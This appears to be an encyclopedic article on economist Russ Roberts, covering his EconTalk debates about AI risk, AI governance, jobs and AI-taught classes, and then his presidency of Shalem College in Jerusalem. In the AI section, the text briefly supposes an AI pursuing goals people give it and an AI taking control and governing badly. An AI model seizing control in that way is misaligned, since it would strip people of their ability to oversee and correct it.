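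According to Econlib's dated list, the 2025 guests were LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, on why AI is good for people; philosopher Jeff Sebo, on whether animals and machines have rights; and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, on AI's past and future. In 2026 Cowen returned to discuss jobs and education. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, came on EconTalk (2026) to discuss the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. On November 9, in EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson explained why people who fear AI keep building it, and worried that they were putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave humans out.

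### What Roberts thinks about extinction

In June 2023, Roberts said he was "more worried than I was a year ago" but not scared, and that perhaps he should be. "I find neither side convincing," he told Mowshowitz. He wanted a believable story of how the disaster would happen, not the mathematical model Cowen had seemed to ask for, because he thought that by the time anyone had data it would be too late. Yudkowsky's story was the most creative he had heard and had raised his fear a little.

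Roberts thought people who worried that AI would destroy humanity had to show both that it could and that it would want to. He didn't think being smarter was enough, since people are much smarter than mice and would often like to be rid of them, yet many mice remain. On whether an AI would want to, he said his vacuum cleaner had never aspired to be a driverless car. He was more afraid of a malicious person using AI, and compared it to an automatic rifle, which is dangerous because of who might pick it up.

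Mowshowitz had good answers to both points. Mice survive because nobody has a cheap way to remove them without damaging everything around them, and people are already working on ways to wipe out mosquitoes. An AI doesn't need to develop its own desires, since people will give it goals. Programmers had already used about a hundred lines of code to make GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, set itself subgoals and pursue them, though not very well. The weakest part of Roberts's case was that he tied having goals to being conscious. A system that pursues a goal someone typed in can do harm whether or not it feels anything. Three years later, Isaacson worried about autonomous agents, which are systems of this kind.

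Roberts was frank about why he might be wrong. Mowshowitz theorized that people like Cowen see a single scale from freedom to control, think society is already much too far toward control, and so defend AI as one of the few areas still free. Roberts found this plausible about himself. He had always favored progress and liked nuclear power, and he wondered whether he was just looking for ways to feel good about staying in that group.

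Roberts had often said on the show that norms would emerge to keep a new technology within human bounds. Now he doubted that would happen for most people, because AI makes life easier and makes its users look smarter. He compared it to website tracking, which he finds creepy but accepts because he is in a hurry. He told listeners to fasten their seat belts, and said he expected some of the most human skills to wither as people turned to AI for things like parenting or romantic advice.

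### Whether AI can govern

His most consistent view about AI comes from Hayek. In 2023 he told Mowshowitz that many social problems don't come from a shortage of data, and that an AI would face the same trade-offs as anyone else. Much of what a planner would need to know isn't recorded anywhere, because it emerges only when circumstances change and people respond. For example, the characters in Roberts's earthquake novel couldn't have told a computer a week before the earthquake what they would pay for a flashlight after it.

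Mowshowitz agreed that human planners fail, but thought this was because one mind can process so little. He said many AIs could each manage a small part of the economy, as Hayek's citizens do, but with far more information. Roberts accepted that an AI might one day read his skin temperature or dopamine, which he can't read himself, and saw that as a reason to be careful about what data people share.

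He made the same argument in February 2026, after Cowen suggested that AI would write better laws than people do. "Governance is almost inherently about trade-offs," Roberts said, so there is nothing to optimize. Cowen answered that he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders, though he expected governments to use AI only as an aid, and Roberts didn't pursue the point.

The argument works against the idea that a clever enough machine could find the one correct policy. It is weaker against Cowen, because he was comparing AI with actual politicians, who face the same trade-offs. To answer Cowen, Roberts would need to add that citizens should make these choices themselves, even if they choose less well than an AI would. The argument also offers little reassurance about extinction, because an AI could take control and then govern badly.

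### Work and meaning

By 2026, the news was focused on worries about jobs. Cowen expected many new jobs in energy, medical trials and even law. Roberts mostly agreed that AI would make people richer, but he was "a little worried about a lot of leisure," and about what would happen to cab and truck drivers if driverless cars arrived quickly, although he said he would always choose a driverless car. Cowen thought trucking would change slowly because drivers also load cargo and deal with customers.

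Roberts and Cowen disagreed about what it means to be better off. Roberts thought Cowen was counting goods and services, and said that "work as a source of meaning is not unimportant in the modern world." He cared about whether people would still have careers in which they could grow, and was fairly hopeful that they would, as long as the economy kept growing.

In June 2023, in the first of the two long conversations, Roberts said his concern about AI had risen over the previous year. In the second, in February 2026, he and Cowen hardly touched on extinction, and he worried about work, leisure and whether people would be happy in the world AI was making. The two conversations therefore don't show a steady rise in his concern, though the choice of guest probably explains part of the difference. He had also become a keener user of AI. In 2023 it was a "novelty item" that he rarely thought to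 use, but by 2026 he was asking it to keep track of the characters in the *Odyssey*.

### Could AI teach a college class?

Cowen wanted colleges to spend about a third of course time teaching students to use AI. He also proposed that each student take one class taught by AI, on a subject the college doesn't offer, such as Tudor England. The AI would draw up the reading list, set quizzes and grade the papers, and a human coach who needn't know the subject would supervise. To deter cheating elsewhere, a college could make students write 2 or 3% of their work in a locked room and call in anyone whose other work was suspiciously better.

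Roberts had tried AI as a tutor and was impressed that it never got tired or bored. He doubted that a student could keep up a conversation with it for a whole semester, or would know what to ask. He thought it suited subjects where the aim is to transfer information, such as how a cell works, but was much less suited to what he valued most in his own education, the hours he spent in graduate school arguing over problem sets with three other students and no instructor. Some of his students at Shalem had come back from war and were reading the *Iliad*, and he didn't think reading it with a machine could be the same as reading it beside others who had also been through war.

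Cowen replied that the AI class could have a group as well, and that Adam Smith had wanted teachers to compete for students. He suggested letting students try the class once and seeing whether they came back. Roberts admires Smith, which makes that argument awkward for him to resist. He called the plan "a very appealing vision" and noted that a coach might cost less than someone with a PhD in classics, but he didn't say whether his college would try it. He could have drawn on *Wild Problems* in his reply. Students can report whether they enjoyed a class, but if college is meant to change what they care about, their earlier preferences are a poor guide to which class they should take.

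## Why did he go to Jerusalem, and what does he do at Shalem College?

Roberts moved to Jerusalem in 2021 to run Shalem College, where students read Homer and Plato aloud in small seminars and talk about them. The college had opened eight years earlier and takes no money from the government.

### From research institute to college

The college grew out of the Shalem Center, a research institute that the American Jewish scholar Yoram Hazony founded in Jerusalem in 1994. Hazony, who had worked for Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to counter post-Zionism, roughly the view that Israel should stop defining itself as a Jewish state. American conservatives provided much of the money. The center published a journal, and its press has brought out Hebrew translations of Western political thought, including Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*.

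The Shalem Center thought Israeli higher education prepared young people well for careers but neglected the humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *The liberal art of nation-building*. In 2009 it applied to the Council for Higher Education, the state regulator, for permission to grant degrees. The council agreed in January 2013, and the first students arrived that autumn. JTA's *Israel’s Shalem Center to offer liberal arts degree* (2013) reported that the college planned to admit 50 students a year and described Shalem as closely linked to Likud, Netanyahu's party.

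An Israeli student normally applies to one department and takes nearly every course there. The Forward's *First American-Style Liberal Arts College Opens Doors In Israel This Fall* called these degrees far more specialized and career-oriented than the one Shalem was offering. Shalem's degree takes four years, and everyone spends the first year on the same core program. Students read the Hebrew Bible, the New Testament, the Quran, Homer, Aristotle, Locke and Jane Austen. They also study some science and take a two-semester course on Zionism. They then specialize in one of three subjects: philosophy and Jewish thought, the Middle East and Islam, or strategy and diplomacy. The liberal arts program continues as a second, compulsory major.

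The college was admitting 75 students a year by July 2026, according to Prinsley's (2026) profile in the *Jewish Chronicle*, *We want students who ask wonderful questions*. Tuition is free because donors pay for it, and no class has more than 25 students. Attendance is compulsory and smartphones are banned. Most students are 23 or 24 when they start, because they have already done their military service.

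### The job offer

Shalem announced the appointment on November 19, 2020, and Roberts took over on March 1, 2021, as its third president, after the historians Martin Kramer and Isaiah Gafni. He said in a tweet, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Russell Roberts update Israel fact of the day* (2020), that he would stay affiliated with Hoover and continue EconTalk.

The board looked for an American to run the college because it wanted to offer an American kind of education. Its chairman, David Messer, told Shalem College that the search committee wanted someone who could bring the American approach to liberal education to Israel and adapt it. Yair Shamir, who led the search, said the United States was the natural place to look because Americans regard the liberal arts as critical to producing "free and responsible citizens." Neither claimed that Roberts had run anything like a college before,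 and Roberts later told Tyler Cowen that the board "took a leap of faith on me there."

Roberts used the offer as an example in *Wild Problems*, his book about decisions that calculation can't settle. At Hoover he could work from home on whatever interested him, so a list of pros and cons clearly favored staying. "Only a fool would take the job," he wrote, in a passage that Reason's *Russ Roberts* quotes. But when he asked who he wanted to be, it was just as obvious that he should accept.

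He was more specific at his first graduation ceremony, two weeks after he arrived. According to Shalem College's *Answering the Call of Duty* (2021), he said some friends had told him the move would be a huge mistake, while others had thought it an easy choice, given his love for Israel and the Jewish people and his passion for this kind of teaching. He described the job as a "calling." Those reasons could have gone on the list too, so the example is a better argument against a narrow list of pros and cons than against lists in general.

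### What he wants students to learn

Roberts thinks a good education should focus less on information and "the right answers" and more on open inquiry and asking the right questions. During summers near Stanford, he often talked to software engineers, who frequently described an emptiness he calls "money without meaning." In his view, most universities don't prepare students to ask what a life well lived is or whether the technology they're building will help people flourish.

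He found a different attitude in Jerusalem. On a bus he sat next to a student who had served in Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit whose veterans often go into well-paid technology jobs. Her parents had wanted her to study somewhere that would help her make money, but she told him she had come to Shalem to develop "my heart, my soul and my brain."

When he took the job, Roberts said he would focus on improving what happened in the classroom and recruiting more top-level faculty. Nine months later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Russ Roberts on Israel and Life as an Immigrant*, he said he was enjoying the classroom work much more than he had expected. He was exposing teachers to different teaching styles, and he wanted course evaluations to be less like a customer survey that asks students to rate the professor from one to five. The rest of the job was fundraising, managing staff and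 dealing with the regulator, which checks the syllabus of every course in a proposed major and, he thought, even the number of toilets per student. He called his own Hebrew "embryonic and mediocre," but his senior managers mostly spoke English, which helped.

His emphasis on questions is in tension with the college's purpose. Shalem College's stated aim, in *All the Questions You (Didn’t Know You) Wanted to Ask About Shalem*, is to produce leading citizens committed to democracy who also have an "unshakeable belief in the historical imperative of a Jewish state." A student who read everything carefully and decided that Israel shouldn't be a Jewish state would have done what Roberts asks, but the college would have failed by its own standard. The college also says that it teaches students to be wary of dogma, and that first-year students examine subjects such as Arab-Israeli identity from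 every angle. Roberts partly reconciles the two aims by comparing a nation's history to a novel. Students will write the next chapter, so they have to understand the earlier ones. This is a good reason to teach Zionist history thoroughly, though it doesn't require students to finish the course as Zionists.

### Cost, size and politics

Students pay no tuition and get a stipend that covers a good part of their living expenses. "We lose money on every student, and we make it up by volume," Roberts joked to Cowen. The college's early gifts give a rough idea of the cost. The Tikvah Fund, its largest donor, gave $12.5 million for the first four years. In 2017, Shalem College announced that the fund had then offered a five-year challenge grant of $16 million. For about 200 students, the second grant would come to around $16,000 per student per year, and challenge grants normally require a college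 to raise more money elsewhere.

The college answers that most private colleges in Israel also get no government funding, but they charge high tuition and fill their lecture halls. It considers small seminars non-negotiable. Roberts had argued in his work on charity that a private system would be more innovative than a public one, though smaller, and Shalem is a fair example of a college that is both innovative and small.

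Shalem is small, with nearly 500 graduates in ten classes by June 2026. The college argues that 75 well-chosen graduates a year could still matter a great deal, because Israel has about 9 million people and, by the college's own estimate, fewer than 1,000 leaders in politics, business and culture. Some graduates have done well. Sapir Bluzer, who graduated in 2018, co-founded a forum representing more than 100,000 families of reservists. But Shalem picks students for their leadership as well as their grades, and says they rank in the top 5% of the country's undergraduates, so they might have done well anyway. Bluzer had started a network of young free-market campaigners before the college could take much credit for her career. To find out how much difference the teaching makes, someone would have to compare graduates with applicants who only just missed getting in.

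The college also cites a national student satisfaction survey, in which it came first among 102 institutions for seven years in a row. Free tuition and classes of 25 would probably please students anywhere, and the survey is close to the kind of customer rating Roberts wants to rely on less.

Critics raised the political objection before the college hired Roberts from the Hoover Institution in 2020. In *More Rightwing Jewish Studies (The Shalem Center)*, Braiterman (2013), a professor of religion at Syracuse University, called the new college part of an American neoconservative project. He thought donors' money protected its ideas from competition, so that it didn't matter if they were bad. He worried more about a think tank turning into a university, which he compared to Hoover granting bachelor's degrees.

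As a free-market economist, Roberts ought to take the point about competition seriously, since students who pay nothing can't show how much they value a course by paying for it. Shalem still faces some competition, because other universities often offer the same students scholarships, and a Shalem degree takes four years they could spend training for a profession.

Shalem says its students come from every part of the country and hold the full range of views. Shalem College's *Executive Leadership* lists one graduate who co-founded a student movement in the Labor party and another who advises a Likud minister. The college chose both for its board, so they don't show what the average student thinks. Selection for service probably narrows the range too, because most Arab citizens of Israel don't serve in the army. When a reader pointed out that Shalem had hired a scholar who wasn't an ideologue,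 Braiterman replied that such people give cover to the ideological work. That reply makes his criticism hard to answer, because no appointment could count against it.

Shalem has also drawn criticism from the right. A commentary from JNS, a Jewish news service, objected that the college gave a platform to Daniel Gordis, who in its view had joined a "left-wing mob" against the conservatism that Shalem's donors had paid to promote. Gordis is now a special adviser to Roberts, so senior staff can evidently disagree with the donors in public.

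### New programs and faculty

The main addition in Roberts's term is the major in Strategy, Diplomacy, and Security, which the regulator approved in early 2022. In Shalem College's *Shalem to Launch New Academic Program in Strategy, Diplomacy, and Security* (2022), Roberts said the founders had wanted to add only majors that prepared students for important areas of public life and existed nowhere else in Israel. The program's central course covers major strategic decisions in history and follows a model from Yale. Students also take part in crisis simulations.

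The first 17 students began the major in January 2024. Shalem College's *Shalem Launches One-of-a-Kind Program in Strategy, Diplomacy, and Security* (2024) described a grant from the William Davidson Foundation for the first two years, and the college planned to increase its intake by half in that time. The college admitted 76 students that autumn. Azar Gat, a historian of war from Tel Aviv University, was due to take over the department in October 2026. Roberts had promised senior appointments of this kind.

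Shalem has also planned a fourth major, in economics and policy, which would suit Roberts's training as an economist. In July 2026 the college still had three majors.

Roberts remained president in early December 2026, and Shalem College had announced no change.

### The college at war

Hamas attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, shortly before the academic year was due to begin. Amir Skoury, a 31-year-old officer about to start his second year at Shalem, was killed fighting at Kibbutz Be'eri. The army called up 60% of the students for the war that followed, and many of the others helped soldiers and people who had left their homes.

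The college postponed the start of the academic year and offered 21 short non-credit courses. Shalem College's *The Learning Goes On* (2024) describes one in which a lecturer took students through the Hamas charter in Arabic, because they had asked to understand the group's ideology. Staff recorded the classes for reservists at the front. In a second round of courses, Roberts taught "Jewish Prayer for Agnostics," the subject of a book he was writing. Other Israeli universities opened at the end of December, but Shalem waited until the army had released its first wave of reservists. It had worked out how late it could start and still cover a full year's material.

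One student, Noam Orion, served about 400 days of active combat duty between October 2023 and 2025 and still graduated. In July 2026, around 60% of students were reservists.

Roberts says the war has changed how they read Homer. The *Iliad* has given those who fought "a language to think about what they just went through." Wives and mothers who waited at home see themselves in the *Odyssey*, where Penelope waits for Odysseus and Telemachus longs for his father. In 2021 Roberts told Cowen that the *Odyssey* was the great book that made most sense of his move to Israel, because it is about the pull of home.

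Before the war, Skoury wrote his final paper on the *Odyssey*, about whether Telemachus is a worthy heir to his father. His teacher, Ido Hevroni, described the paper at the June 2026 graduation, according to Shalem College's *Worthy Heirs to a Tradition* (2026). Roberts told the graduates he would have forgiven them for finding their studies "too intellectual, too abstract" in wartime, but that he had never seen them waver.

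At least one Shalem student had doubts about studying philosophy after the war. Itay Arnon, who had fought at Kibbutz Kfar Aza, says in Shalem College's *From Loss to Learning and Living for Now* (2026) that it felt abstract after so many friends had died. He told the lecturer this after his first Greek philosophy class. The lecturer replied that Socrates and Xenophon had also been soldiers, and that facing death had made them think harder about how to live. Arnon found this persuasive. His story supports Roberts's view that old books can help people who have been to war, though Arnon needed a teacher to show him the connection.

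### What he says in public about Israel

Roberts has a Substack newsletter called *Listening to the Sirens*, a title that fits both air-raid sirens and the singers who tempt Odysseus. He also talks about Israel in interviews. In November 2023, *Reason* spoke to him about the October 7 attack and its aftermath, and AEI's *Learning in War-Time* (2025) covered the war's effect on Israeli campuses.

He speaks as a committed supporter of Israel. After six months there, he told Cowen he was surprised by how much national pride he felt and how little he now followed American politics. He was moved by the ruins of Gamala, a Jewish town on the Golan Heights that the Romans destroyed. Israel captured the Golan from Syria in 1967, and most countries still regard it as occupied; Roberts acknowledged that the area was "still controversial in some quarters." He thought Israelis were more united than their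 shouting in parliament suggested, mainly because of the threat from outside. Roberts and Cowen (2022), in *A Newly Arrived Economist’s Impressions of Israel*, also discussed the benefits of ending the government's monopoly on certifying food as kosher.

One of his judgments from that conversation looks worse now. Cowen asked whether Israel's security had come to depend more on technology than on soldiers. "You'd think so," Roberts said, adding that the army needed fewer people than it had 20 years earlier. Less than two years later, Israel mobilized about half a million troops at the peak, according to Gat in Shalem College's *Acclaimed Scholar of War Azar Gat Becomes New Chair of the Department* (2026). More than half of Roberts's students were called up. Gat still argues that Israel should invest more in military technology, and he credits that technology and the soldiers' determination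 for Israel's success in the fighting. Other Israelis think relying on technology had left the army with too few field units.
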